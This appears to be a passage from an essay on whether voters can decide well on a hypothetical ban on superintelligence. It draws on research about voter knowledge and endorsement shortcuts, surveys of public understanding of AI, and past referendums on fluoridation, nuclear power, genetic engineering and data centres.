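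Caplan's use of economists' opinions as the standard of truth is an obvious weakness, because economists can be wrong together too, for the same reasons as the forecasters who missed the recession. In 1996 most economists thought the public worried too much about foreign competition, but later research by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that Chinese imports had caused large and lasting job losses in some parts of the United States. This makes the public's pessimism look less foolish, though it doesn't prove that import restrictions would have been wise. Someone who believes that foreign aid is too high also won't necessarily vote badly, because each candidate combines positions on many issues.

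Caplan builds on Downs to explain why voters' errors lean in one direction. False beliefs can be comforting or feel loyal, and if a single vote changes nothing, acting on them at the ballot box does the believer no harm. He calls this rational irrationality. It predicts that people will be most careless where the pleasant belief differs from the true one, so their errors will not be random.

Party loyalty can produce errors that don't cancel out. The American Prospect quotes two examples from Bartels. In 1988, a majority of strong Democrats told a survey that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, a Republican, though it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 per cent. In 1996, a majority of Republicans believed that the budget deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, a Democrat, though it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. The two parties' biases didn't balance each other on either question,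 because the true answer favoured one party and so all the partisan errors were in the same direction. Whether the majority got the answer right would then depend largely on which party had more supporters that year.

### Voting by endorsement

Ignorant voters may not be guessing. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated ballot measures about car insurance, none of which lined up with the main political parties. The insurance industry spent more than $65 million on the campaigns, trial lawyers $15 million and consumer activists $2 million. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed voters on whether they knew what the measures would do and what position the insurance industry took on each.

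Voters who did badly on the questions about content but knew where the industry stood voted much like those who did well on both, with the two groups differing by less than three percentage points on all five measures. Voters who did badly and didn't know where the industry stood differed from the best-informed group by 8 to 49 points.

Anyone can use this reasoning. A driver who wants cheaper insurance knows that insurers want to charge more, so if they are spending heavily to pass a measure, she can vote against it without reading it. She doesn't have to like or trust them. Because she understands their interests, their position is as useful to her as a friend's would be.

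Lupia's result looks weaker when knowledge is scored more strictly. His scale gave voters credit for every wrong option they left blank, so someone ticking boxes at random had about an even chance of counting as well informed. If only ticked answers count, and wrong ones lose a point, the gap between the best-informed voters and the uninformed voters who knew the industry's position rises to between 3 and 8 points. For uninformed voters who didn't know it, the gap is 11 to 36 points. Knowing the industry's position still helps a good deal, but it no longer looks like a full replacement for being well informed.

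Lupia's dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), shows that voters can vote in their own interest without understanding an issue, but also that rational voters who lack certain kinds of information can vote for the outcome they like least. Wealthy interests can exploit this. In the 1988 campaign, insurers channelled money through organisations that looked like consumer groups, and voters who took the names at face value would have followed the endorsements and voted against their own interests.

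In a 1998 book, *The Democratic Dilemma*, Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins worked out when such shortcuts are reliable. They told Newswise (1998) that a reasoned choice requires "the ability to predict the consequences of actions", not full information. An endorsement gives a voter that ability only if the endorser knows what the measure would do and the voter has a reason to trust what the endorser says. That reason can come from a long record, well-known interests, penalties for lying, a way to check claims, or a law that makes groups disclose their spending, which also shows how much they care.

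A later study, *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* by Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, tested whether endorsements help people vote for what they want. The researchers interviewed 1,002 voters in San Diego as they left the polls in November 2008. Proposition 7, which was on the ballot, would have required California's utilities to get half their energy from renewable sources by 2025. Early in each interview, the researchers asked whether people favoured requiring much more renewable energy even if it meant higher bills. Later they asked how people had voted on the proposition, whether they knew two facts about it, and whether they knew that the gas and electricity companies opposed it.

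Only 2.4 per cent knew both facts and the companies' position. About 26 per cent had voted against their stated preference. As Lupia had found, voters who knew the companies' position matched their votes to their preferences as well as voters who knew the facts, but in this case neither group did better than voters who knew nothing.

One explanation is that the preference question was too crude. A person could want renewable energy and still think Proposition 7 was a bad law, in which case a "no" vote wasn't a mistake. Burnett and colleagues reply that the supporters of renewable energy who voted "yes" would then have been in error, which is not much more encouraging. The sample was also unusually well educated (72 per cent of those over 25 had a degree), so it may have missed the people whom an endorsement would help most.

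Mismatches in San Diego were much more common among voters who favoured more renewable energy than among those who opposed it. Of those in favour, 36 per cent voted no, while 12.5 per cent of opponents voted yes. Burnett and colleagues interpret this as a "defensive no", in which cautious people reject a complicated measure. At those rates, about 72 per cent of voters would have to favour a proposal for it to pass.

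If confused voters tend to vote no, the wording of an AI ballot would be very important. A voter who finds the question too complicated and votes no would be voting to permit superintelligence if the ballot asked whether to ban it, but to ban it if the ballot asked whether to permit it. If 60 per cent of voters favoured a ban and voters made errors at San Diego's rates, a proposal to ban superintelligence would get about 44 per cent of the vote and fail. A proposal to permit it would get only about 33 per cent, so the ban would stand.

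### What a quiz leaves out

The San Diego result also supports a long-standing complaint about knowledge surveys. Lupia's *How Elitism Undermines the Study of Voter Competence* (2006) argued that academics choose quiz questions because they value the answers, without showing that voters need those answers to choose well. Somebody who can't name the Chief Justice may know whether she can afford a higher electricity bill. In San Diego, voters who failed every question about Proposition 7 matched their votes to their preferences as often as other voters did.

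Pew Research Center replies that quiz questions don't capture everything people know about politics but are a good proxy for it. Delli Carpini answers instead that using shortcuts takes knowledge too. A voter can't use the utilities' opposition as a shortcut without knowing that they opposed the measure, what they want and how that relates to what she wants. He also cites evidence that better-informed people are less likely to change their opinions in response to misleading information and more likely to change them in response to relevant information. That trait would be valuable in a campaign about AI, and it probably comes more from the habit of following politics than from knowing any single fact in the quiz.

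The complaint applies more strongly to AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences on AI policy, counts respondents as having high knowledge if they correctly answer three factual questions, whose answers are face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. A person could get all three right without having thought about whether anyone can control a system more intelligent than its makers. No quiz could test voters' knowledge of that question, the most important one for their vote, because nobody knows the answer yet.

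### What people know about AI

Nearly all Americans say they have heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) found that in February 2026, 48 per cent of adults said they had heard or read a lot about it and another 48 per cent a little. In 2022, only 26 per cent said they had heard a lot. About half of adults used chatbots, but only 18 per cent of all adults were extremely or very confident in their ability to do so. When asked which technology first came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction.

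These are people's own reports of exposure, and somebody can hear a lot about AI without learning how it works. Tests of knowledge give lower figures. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the full data from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by Tavern Research and the Searchlight Institute, a think tank. Of those surveyed, 86 per cent knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, 51 per cent knew that AI can make things up, and only 39 per cent knew that chatbots learn to write by reading huge amounts of text.

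In the survey, 28 per cent of respondents chose the correct description of how an AI system answers a question, which is that it predicts which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45 per cent thought that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21 per cent that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent that a person in the background writes each reply.

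In this small, direct test of the miracle of aggregation, the errors did not cancel out. Random guessing would give each of the four options 25 per cent, so the correct answer did barely better than chance. If the errors had been random, the wrong answers would have received about equal shares. Instead, respondents who got it wrong mostly chose the database, probably because it sounds like a search engine, which nearly everyone has used. In a vote among these respondents on how a chatbot works, that wrong answer would have won by 17 points.

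The same people would have got the other three questions right by vote. On how AI learns, 39 per cent chose the correct answer, while 33 per cent thought programmers had written down rules. Some of those who chose the database could also be defended, since many chatbots now search the web before they answer. But the mistake could still affect a vote, because anyone who thinks that a chatbot retrieves answers people have already written may find it hard to believe that a later system could do something its makers never intended.

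Using AI doesn't seem to correct the mistake. Among regular users, 27 per cent chose the right answer and 44 per cent chose the database, almost the same as everyone else. People who never used AI were slightly more likely than users to know that it makes things up. So a growing number of users won't by itself produce a better-informed electorate.

Knowledge of terminology follows use a little more closely. In April 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans what "LLM" stands for. The correct answer, "large language model" (the kind of system behind a chatbot), was given by 34 per cent of respondents and 41 per cent of daily users. Another 48 per cent weren't sure. Most of those who didn't know said so, as they did on Pew's political questions, whereas the Searchlight percentages leave no room for unsure respondents. A referendum falls between the two, because voters can leave the question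 blank but many won't. In San Diego, about one voter in eight skipped Proposition 7.

Comparison with an older quiz suggests that Americans' understanding of AI has lagged behind their exposure to it. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2025. In a 2023 Pew quiz, reported by IT-Online, 32 per cent knew how large language models produce their answers and 42 per cent knew what a deepfake is. When Searchlight asked a similar question in 2025, 28 per cent answered correctly. The wording differed, so the lower score isn't evidence that people had become more ignorant.

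Voters on a ban would also need to judge international competition. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI. Of those asked, 36 per cent said China, 12 per cent said the United States, 18 per cent said the two were about equal and 33 per cent weren't sure. American companies had the strongest publicly available models at the time, so if the question is about models, three times as many people chose the wrong country as the right one. If it is about factory robots or the number of engineers, those who chose China may have been right. A voter who wrongly believes that the United States is already behind may reject a ban for fear of falling further back, and here too the errors wouldn't cancel.

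### Do informed people want a different policy?

Bartels's and Althaus's method could in principle show how much ignorance would distort a vote on superintelligence. A researcher would test people's knowledge of AI, record their views on a ban, and estimate what each group of voters would want if it knew as much as its best-informed members. The available evidence on AI is much cruder.

Education can serve as a rough stand-in for knowledge. In polling by the research firm Echelon Insights, 52 per cent of American voters with a college degree expected AI to help humanity and 28 per cent expected it to do harm. Their optimism had risen sharply since July 2023, while voters without degrees still had mixed views and were more often unsure. Support for regulation hadn't fallen, even as optimism rose.

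We can't infer from the graduates' optimism what everyone would believe if they knew more. Graduates may understand AI better, but they may also expect to gain more from it, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. In the Searchlight data, graduates were more likely to know how AI learns and that it makes things up, so knowledge could explain some of the difference, but we don't know how much.

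German evidence suggests that politics also matters. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a 2023 national survey to model which answers depended on which others. Awareness of the European Union's planned rules depended on whether people looked for information about AI. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. If views on AI policy follow party loyalty more than information, a public education campaign might teach many people about AI but change few votes.

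### Whose endorsement would help on AI?

Voters who know little about AI could do as the Californian drivers did and look at who supports a ban. Lupia and McCubbins's conditions require an endorser who understands the question and whose motives voters can work out. The companies that build AI meet the first condition better than most, but their motives are harder to judge than an insurer's. A company might back a ban on superintelligence because it fears the technology or because it has fallen behind its rivals and wants them to stop, and it might oppose a ban because it has good evidence of safety or just because it wants the profits.

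An endorsement is most informative when it clearly goes against the endorser's interests. If an electricity company supported a measure that would halve its income, voters could reasonably conclude that it had other reasons to think the measure was good. To judge an AI company's endorsement of a ban in the same way, voters would need to know whether the ban would hurt or help its business, which could depend on unpublished research. Two voters could therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same endorsement.

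Voters can't settle the matter by relying on trust either. In a survey by the AI policy organisation Fathom (2025), 56 per cent of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50 per cent trusted technology companies and 35 per cent trusted the federal government. In a CNN poll the following June, reported by Good Morning America, 69 per cent trusted AI companies only a little or not at all. The questions differed, but such a large gap suggests that many people haven't formed a firm view of the companies. Independent experts are trusted most, but they publicly disagree about superintelligence, so a voter who follows the experts still has to choose which ones.

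Party labels, the most familiar shortcut in most elections, haven't been stable on AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70 to 61 per cent, while among Democrats it rose by 20 points to 74 per cent. The White House passed from the Democrats to the Republicans in between. Those answers probably reflect what people thought of the president more than anything they had learned about AI, and a voter who adopted a party's position in 2024 might have had to reverse it two years later.

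New endorsers can earn a reputation, as the insurance industry did over decades of selling policies and fighting claims. Voters learned what insurers wanted from their own insurance bills. They could learn about endorsers on AI in the same way, through smaller votes on issues such as data centres or chatbots for children, if they later saw whose predictions had come true. Some of that knowledge would carry over to a ballot on superintelligence, but an organisation could be right about electricity prices for ten years and have no special insight into whether anyone can control a superintelligent system.

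## How have voters decided on new technologies before?

No country has voted on superintelligence, but voters have decided on other technologies that were new to them. Those votes are the closest thing to a track record, and some are old enough that later evidence might show which side was right.

### Fluoride in drinking water

On 25 January 1945, Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first American city to add fluoride to its water to prevent tooth decay. The start had been delayed, and residents complained of rashes and weight gain earlier that month, before the city had added any fluoride. Chadwick, Lamia and Zaro-Moore describe these complaints in a review for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. They also report that studies published between 1956 and 1979 found 50 to 70 per cent less decay in the permanent teeth of children who drank fluoridated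 water. From the 1950s on, most major dental and medical associations strongly supported fluoridation.

American communities held 1,009 referendums on water fluoridation between 1950 and 1967 and rejected it in 59 per cent of them. Between 1980 and 1988 they rejected it in 64 per cent of another 150 referendums, though supporters won 19 of the 32 held from 1989 to 1994. In the 1980s, city councils and other governing bodies adopted fluoridation in about three cases out of four, while voters approved it in roughly one in three.

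That comparison probably makes the councils look better than it should. Opponents who organised petitions and letter-writing campaigns could frighten local politicians into leaving the decision to a referendum, so referendums tended to be held in towns where opponents were already campaigning.

Polls before a campaign often showed a large majority for fluoridation, but the same town then voted against it. *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy* (Martin, 1989) summarises an explanation that Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in *Science* in 1968. Sapolsky argued that voters hear conflicting claims during the campaign from people who all appear to be experts. Most can't tell how much more authority the American Dental Association has than, say, the American Academy of Nutrition. They notice only that experts disagree, so they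 vote no because it looks like the safe choice. Sapolsky concluded that the experience seemed to confirm "the inappropriateness of direct citizen involvement in policy-making".

A confused voter can reasonably vote against fluoridation if the harm that critics describe would be far worse than tooth decay, even if there is only a small chance that the critics are right. Opponents therefore didn't need to win the scientific argument as long as voters stayed unsure who was right.

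If fluoridation was the correct choice, Sapolsky's account also implies that voters became less competent as they heard more, because most would have voted correctly before the campaign but voted wrongly after it. This gives reason to doubt that a long public debate about AI would by itself make voters more reliable.

Critics have challenged Sapolsky's explanation on several grounds. Chadwick and colleagues cite Darcy and Laver, who objected in 1990 that it doesn't explain why some opposition campaigns raise doubts and others fail to. Darcy and Laver proposed instead that mayors and other established leaders back the measure at first but go quiet once the argument turns nasty, and voters take their silence as a cue, much as they would an endorsement. A study of more than 700 cities by Crain, Katz and Rosenthal lends this some support, as it found that fluoridation was more likely to pass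 where the mayor and civic organisations supported it.

The Washington Post column *Public Finds Conflicts in Fluoridation Vote* (1969), published a few months after Sapolsky's article, argued that voters knew the limits of their technical knowledge and were partly voting on whether to make others drink fluoridated water. Many people who wanted fluoride themselves would hesitate to impose it on a neighbour who objected, however far-fetched the objection. The columnist, who favoured fluoridation, suggested adding fluoride only in alternate weeks, so that objectors could store water from the weeks without it. Nobody seems to have tried this, but the suggestion shows how a yes-or-no ballot can leave out a compromise that most people could accept.

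Martin complains that social scientists assumed fluoridation was right and then asked what was wrong with the voters. They paid little attention to scientists who disagreed, such as Philip Sutton, who argued in 1960 that the classic American fluoridation trials all had serious flaws in their methods.

Later research has supported Martin's complaint more than his opponents might have expected. The National Toxicology Program's *NTP monograph on the state of the science concerning fluoride exposure* (2024) concluded, with moderate confidence, that higher fluoride exposure, such as from drinking water with more than 1.5 milligrams per litre, is associated with lower IQ in children. American water systems aim for 0.7 milligrams per litre, and the programme called for more studies of exposures below 1.5. ADA News' *National Toxicology Program releases fluoride exposure monograph* reports that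 the American Dental Association continued to endorse fluoridation and pointed out that the finding concerned more than twice the recommended level.

The benefits have shrunk too. Cochrane's *Water fluoridation less effective now than in past* describes a 2024 review of 157 studies, which found that the benefit had declined since fluoride toothpaste became common in the 1970s. Fluoridation may now lead to only slightly less decay in children's baby teeth, according to Cochrane's *Does adding fluoride to water supplies prevent tooth decay?*

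Newer research on fluoride and the brain has been more reassuring, at least for some groups. *Tracking 10,317 members of Wisconsin's high school class of 1957* (Brown, 2026) reports that people who grew up with fluoridated water had no lower IQ at 16 than classmates who didn't, and no weaker thinking skills later in life, once researchers allowed for family background. *Does Fluoride in Drinking Water Actually Damage Your Brain?* (Prada, 2026) describes a separate study of nearly 2,500 adults that found no link between decades of exposure and poorer cognitive performance. But most of the Wisconsin class were born around 1939, before any city had fluoridated its water, so that study provides little evidence about exposure in the womb. The US Environmental Protection Agency was still reviewing the health risks in 2026.

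None of this shows that the voters of the 1950s were right. Fluoride toothpaste was not yet in common use, so the benefit they turned down was about as large as it has ever been. The usual dose, around 1 milligram per litre, was also below the level at which the National Toxicology Program reports a consistent association with lower IQ. Some opponents claimed that fluoridation was a communist plot, and someone who voted no in 1955 for that reason doesn't deserve much credit for a finding about IQ in 2024. Still, a careful social scientist today would have at least some doubt that every rejection was an error, as a social scientist in 1968 would have assumed.

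Votes can track the evidence badly, as they did on fluoridation in San Antonio, Texas. Voters there rejected it by 68 to 32 percent in 1966 (Scudder and Spitzer, *San Antonio's Battle Over Fluoridation*) and approved it in 2000, although its dental benefit had fallen by then. If either vote was a mistake, it was more likely the first, when the case for fluoride was stronger.

Some evidence also suggests that better-informed places vote differently. *Helpful Lessons from CWF Referenda*, a summary by the pro-fluoridation campaign I Like My Teeth, describes a study of more than 900 voting precincts in three large cities between 2000 and 2013. Support for fluoridation was about 12 points higher in precincts that scored one standard deviation higher in health literacy, the ability to find and use medical information. The difference could be due to knowledge, or to the wealth and trust in doctors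 that tend to go with it.

If fluoridation was right in every town, majorities decided correctly in 41 per cent of the 1,009 early referendums. These can't be treated as 1,009 separate tests of the jury theorem, because opponents had national networks that circulated the same literature everywhere, so the towns' mistakes were not independent. The split does suggest that local circumstances mattered a great deal. The scientific evidence was the same in every town in any given year, yet the problem was easy in Dietrich and Spiekermann's sense in some towns and difficult in others, presumably because of who campaigned and who kept quiet.

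### Nuclear power in Austria

On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up Zwentendorf, the country's first nuclear power station, which was already finished. They rejected this by 50.5 per cent to 49.5, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the station has never produced nuclear power.

Bruno Kreisky, the Social Democratic chancellor, had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought about reactors. If around 15,000 supporters of the power station, about one voter in 200, voted no to remove him, that would have been enough to decide the result. Voters rejected the power station, but Kreisky stayed in office and his party increased its majority at the next election.

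In 1976 and 1977 the government had organised public debates between scientists for and against nuclear power, hoping to inform people. People mainly learned that scientists disagreed, and on Sapolsky's account such disagreement produces a no vote.

The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania happened less than five months after the referendum, and the Chernobyl accident followed in 1986. Many Austrians understandably felt that these events had proved them right, but comparisons with other fuels suggest otherwise. In *Electricity generation and health*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson (2007) estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, and nuclear power less than 0.1. Coal's death rate remains higher even with high estimates of the Chernobyl toll. Austrian utilities later built a coal-fired station a few kilometres from Zwentendorf,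 using some of the power lines meant for the reactor.

By that measure, the majority chose the more dangerous source of electricity. But they voted only on whether to start a reactor, not on coal, and each voter had to work out alone what would replace the reactor. A ban on superintelligence would raise the same difficulty, because its value depends on what developers would do instead, which wouldn't be on the ballot.

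### Sweden's three lines

Nuclear power split Sweden's governing coalition, which collapsed in October 1978. On 4 April 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, the Social Democratic leader Olof Palme dropped his opposition to a referendum on nuclear power, and the other parties agreed to one within hours, according to All Our Yesterdays' *April 4 1979 Olof Palme u turns on nuclear referendum* (2026). Six reactors were running at the time, and six more were finished, under construction or planned.

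Sweden's parties couldn't agree on a yes-or-no question about nuclear power, so in March 1980 voters chose among three "lines". Folkkampanjen, an anti-nuclear campaign, describes what each line proposed and reports the results.

| Option | What it proposed | Share of vote |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Phase out nuclear power as fast as the need for electricity, jobs and welfare allowed | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | The same, with public ownership of important nuclear plants and limits on electric heating in new homes | 39.1% |
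| Line 3 | Start no more reactors, and close the six in operation within ten years | 38.7% |

The other 3.3 per cent handed in blank ballots. No line on the ballot kept nuclear power permanently, so voters who wanted that had to pick a plan to end it. In practice, Lines 1 and 2 meant starting the new reactors and using them for decades.

The CIA's memorandum *Sweden* (1980), written twelve days after the Swedish referendum on nuclear power, reported that voters had accepted an expansion from six reactors to as many as twelve by 58 per cent to 39. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sweden's vote for -- and against -- nuclear power* (1980) stressed instead that the most open-ended option had done badly and that the most popular one would phase out the plants in 25 years. Both readings are accurate, because about 97 per cent of voters chose a text that would end nuclear power, including the 58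 per cent who chose one that would double it first.

The three-way ballot also came close to producing a winner that most voters opposed. Lines 1 and 2 shared most of their wording and split the votes of people who wanted the new reactors to run. If a little over 0.2 per cent of voters had moved from Line 2 to Line 3, Line 3 would have come first, and its supporters could have claimed victory with the 58 per cent majority still against them. List and Goodin's result for several options does not rule this out, because a near-copy of the correct option can draw away enough votes for a wrong one to come first, even if voters are as competent as before.

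Parliament settled on twelve reactors and a phase-out by 2010, a date that was not on the ballot. It later abandoned the deadline, and half of the twelve still run. Two of the closures, at Barsebäck in 1999 and 2005, were political decisions. Staffan Qvist and Barry Brook (2015), in *Environmental and health impacts of a policy to phase out nuclear power in Sweden*, estimated that these closures had led to about 2,400 avoidable deaths by 2014, because fossil fuels elsewhere in Europe replaced the lost electricity. That figure depends heavily on which power stations Qvist and Brook assume supplied the replacement. If it is even roughly right, the Swedish majority made a good decision in running the reactors but a mistake in promising to close them.

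Some of the voters weren't weighing safety at all. The Christian Science Monitor reported that observers attributed the strong pro-nuclear vote near the plants partly to jobs. People who lived beside a reactor may also have known more about it and worried less, and we can't separate these two explanations using the vote totals.

### Genetic engineering in Switzerland

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, and they have used this power twice on genetic engineering. The 1998 initiative would have banned genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. The drug industry campaigned heavily against it. Scientists, including Nobel laureates, marched through Zurich to warn that it would cripple medical research. Two-thirds of voters rejected the initiative.

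In 2005 a narrower initiative proposed a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops and keeping genetically modified farm animals, but allowed research to continue. The government and a majority in parliament recommended rejecting it, while farmers' and consumers' groups supported it. In the vote, 55.7 per cent of voters and every canton approved it.

Voters sided with most scientists in the first vote and against many of them in the second, but they hadn't necessarily changed their minds. A person could reasonably believe both that modified mice help to cure cancer and that modified maize does nothing for a Swiss shopper, and vote accordingly each time.

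It is hard to know how much these voters understood. Researchers have surveyed Swiss voters after national ballots since 1977 in the VOX studies, but they measure knowledge mainly by asking whether people remember what the proposals were about. Someone could pass that test without knowing what a gene is. Surveys in the neighbouring European Union asked people whether it was true that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while genetically modified ones do. Only about 35 per cent knew this was false in 1996, and 41 per cent in 2005. If the Swiss were similar, most people voting on genetically modified food would not have known that ordinary tomatoes contain genes.

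The moratorium did lead the government to commission a national research programme, NRP 59, to find the answer. It ran about thirty projects at a cost of 12 million francs. Some of these grew modified wheat in open fields, where vandals destroyed part of it. In 2012 the programme reported that it had found no harm to health or the environment from genetic modification as such. It also found that the modified crops then available would bring Swiss farmers little economic benefit, partly because of the cost of keeping them apart from other crops.

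Many of the 55.7 per cent seem to have been wrong about the danger, but they may still have been right to vote for the moratorium, which cost the country very little and allowed time for the research. Under the jury theorem, a vote is correct if it is for the better option, whatever the voter's reasons. A voter who chose that option because of a false belief about tomatoes counts as correct, while one who understood genetics but chose the other option after misjudging the farm economics does not. A good result is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, which matters when predicting how the same voters will do on the next question.

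The research didn't end the moratorium, either. Parliament extended it after the programme reported and has done so several times since. A prohibition on superintelligence "until its developers show that it is safe" would probably also outlast a scientific report that found no special danger, because some of its supporters would have other reasons for wanting it.

### People who oppose modified food most strongly

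Voters' ignorance about genes would do less damage if those who knew little realized it and didn't vote, but the strongest opponents of genetically modified food tend to overestimate their knowledge. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) asked a representative sample of American adults how strongly they opposed genetically modified food and how well they understood it, then gave them a true-or-false test on science and genetics. As opposition rose, test scores fell and people rated their own understanding more highly. People with moderate views who thought they knew more generally did, whereas the strongest opponents who thought they knew more tended to know less.

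Samples from the United States, France and Germany gave similar results, and so did questions about gene therapy, a medical use of the same technology. Questions about climate change, on which Americans' views follow party loyalty, did not. The pattern may not hold for AI either, since views on AI might also follow party loyalty.

A larger set of studies by Nicholas Light, Fernbach and colleagues (2022), *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues*, found the same combination of low knowledge and high confidence across seven subjects taken together, including vaccines and nuclear power. It found the same pattern for Covid-19 measures. The two papers share authors and methods, so this is not a very independent replication.

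The 2019 findings have limits that matter for voting. The main result concerns the most extreme opponents of modified food, but more than nine in ten participants had some objection to it. The test covered textbook science, not farming or regulation. For many people, the objection is also moral. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016) found that 64 per cent of a sample of Americans opposed modified food, and that most of those opponents said it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits or how small the risks. Learning more genetics might not change such a person's vote, though in an experiment by Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues (2019), students who spent five weeks learning the science came to see modified food more favourably.

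Misplaced confidence could still affect a result through turnout. Suppose a tenth of the public is strongly against a technology and the rest favour it by 60 to 40. If everyone votes, the technology wins with 54 per cent. If 90 per cent of the strong opponents vote but only 40 per cent of everyone else does, it loses with 48 per cent. These numbers are invented, and Fernbach and colleagues didn't measure turnout, but the example's overall turnout of 45 per cent is close to Switzerland's in 1998 and 2005.

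The researchers also defined the right view by scientific consensus. That's reasonable for genetically modified food, where a consensus exists. But on superintelligence, a confident opponent and a confident supporter could each find distinguished scientists who agree with them.

### Data centres in November 2026

The most recent votes connected with AI concerned the buildings that house it. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten American states on 3 November 2026. The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 40 of them. (Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 47 measures and 46 wins.)

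According to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), voters approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, along with zoning rules, non-binding statements of opposition and a few other limits. They also rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres, including four that would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio. None of these votes decided whether anyone may build powerful AI, which the Bloomington ordinance was meant to settle.

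These results help show whether confused people just vote no, a question the older votes leave open. The restrictive side won 27 contests where it needed a yes and 13 where it needed a no, so voters were evidently following the substance. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could go ahead. Lundry notes that the wording never mentioned data centres. The restrictive side averaged 76 per cent on measures that mentioned them and 64 per cent on those that didn't.

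People's reasons were mostly local. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility bills and water and air pollution, and quotes an organiser in northern Florida who heard about bills and data centres at almost every door. More than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives. In a national survey of registered voters that Lundry cites, 23 per cent named higher electricity bills as their worry about data centres, 15 per cent harms from AI, 15 per cent strain on the grid and 13 per cent water use. OpenAI paid for the survey, and it has an interest in opposition to data centres being about bills rather than AI.

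Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reaches a similar conclusion without that problem. In the spring of 2026, 71 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53 per cent who opposed a nuclear power station. Asked to explain why in their own words, half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, with water and energy at 18 per cent each. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as utility bills. Concern about AI itself accounted for most of the rest, so it was a real part of the opposition but a smaller one than the use of resources.

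New Jersey voters opposed data centres more the closer they were to home. Lundry reports that these voters split 40 to 40 on data centres nationally, while 52 per cent opposed them in the state and 65 per cent in their own town. A data centre uses local water and land, but most of the people who use its computing live elsewhere. Each town could therefore be right about its own interests while the towns together produced a result that the same voters wouldn't choose for the country.

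Whether voters were right about their electricity bills depends on where they lived. Ryan Wiser and colleagues (2025), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that American states where electricity demand had grown fastest tended to see smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. But voters in Ohio, who decided 21 of the measures, had decent grounds to expect higher bills, because the independent monitor of their regional electricity market blamed data centres for more than $9 billion of extra costs in a single year.

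The landslides also didn't depend on any one belief. In Lundry's count, the restrictive side's median share was about 77 per cent. If the national survey describes these towns, the restrictive side would still have had about 54 per cent even if everyone whose main worry was bills had changed sides. Because voters had different reasons, it is less likely that one false claim decided the result, but the result is also harder to interpret, since no single reason had a majority behind it.

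### What can these votes prove?

The four national votes, one in Austria, one in Sweden and two in Switzerland, are limited evidence of how often majorities are right about new technologies, partly because there are so few of them. Suppose an observer decides that majorities got two of the four right. If she started with no idea how often majorities are right on such questions, she should now be 95 per cent confident that the figure lies between 15 and 85 per cent. Others could also dispute her judgement of which votes were right. An Austrian who cares most about radioactive waste and one who cares most about coal smoke could disagree about whether voters were right on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, even if both knew the evidence well.

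The votes aren't a fair sample either. Nobody held a referendum on refrigerators or antibiotics, and Chadwick and colleagues point out that milk pasteurisation and water chlorination also met fierce opposition but rarely went to the ballot. Voters mostly got the technologies that politicians found too controversial to decide on themselves. Writers then pick out the votes with surprising results, because a town that approved fluoride without a fight is a less interesting case study. Both kinds of selection probably make voters look worse than they are. But a vote on superintelligence would also concern a technology that politicians found too controversial to decide on, so this biased sample may be more relevant than a fair one.

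A good outcome doesn't show that a decision was good, especially when the danger is rare. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100 chance of a disastrous accident over its lifetime. In 99 cases out of 100, the people who approved it will see no such accident, whether or not the risk was worth taking. Researchers can estimate the risk of nuclear power today only because hundreds of reactors have run for decades in countries that approved them. Austrians who voted against nuclear power benefit from that knowledge. The Swiss likewise benefited from being able to watch American farmers grow modified maize for years. If one country permitted superintelligence and lost control of it, other countries might not be able to study the results.

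People could also reverse almost all of these decisions. Voters in San Antonio changed their minds about fluoride, Sweden dropped its deadline, and Switzerland wrote an expiry date into its moratorium. Portland, Oregon, approved fluoridation in 1978 and repealed it in 1980, before any fluoride had reached the taps. Reversal couldn't repair everything, since a child who lost teeth in the meantime didn't get them back, but the next electorate could still correct a wrong vote.

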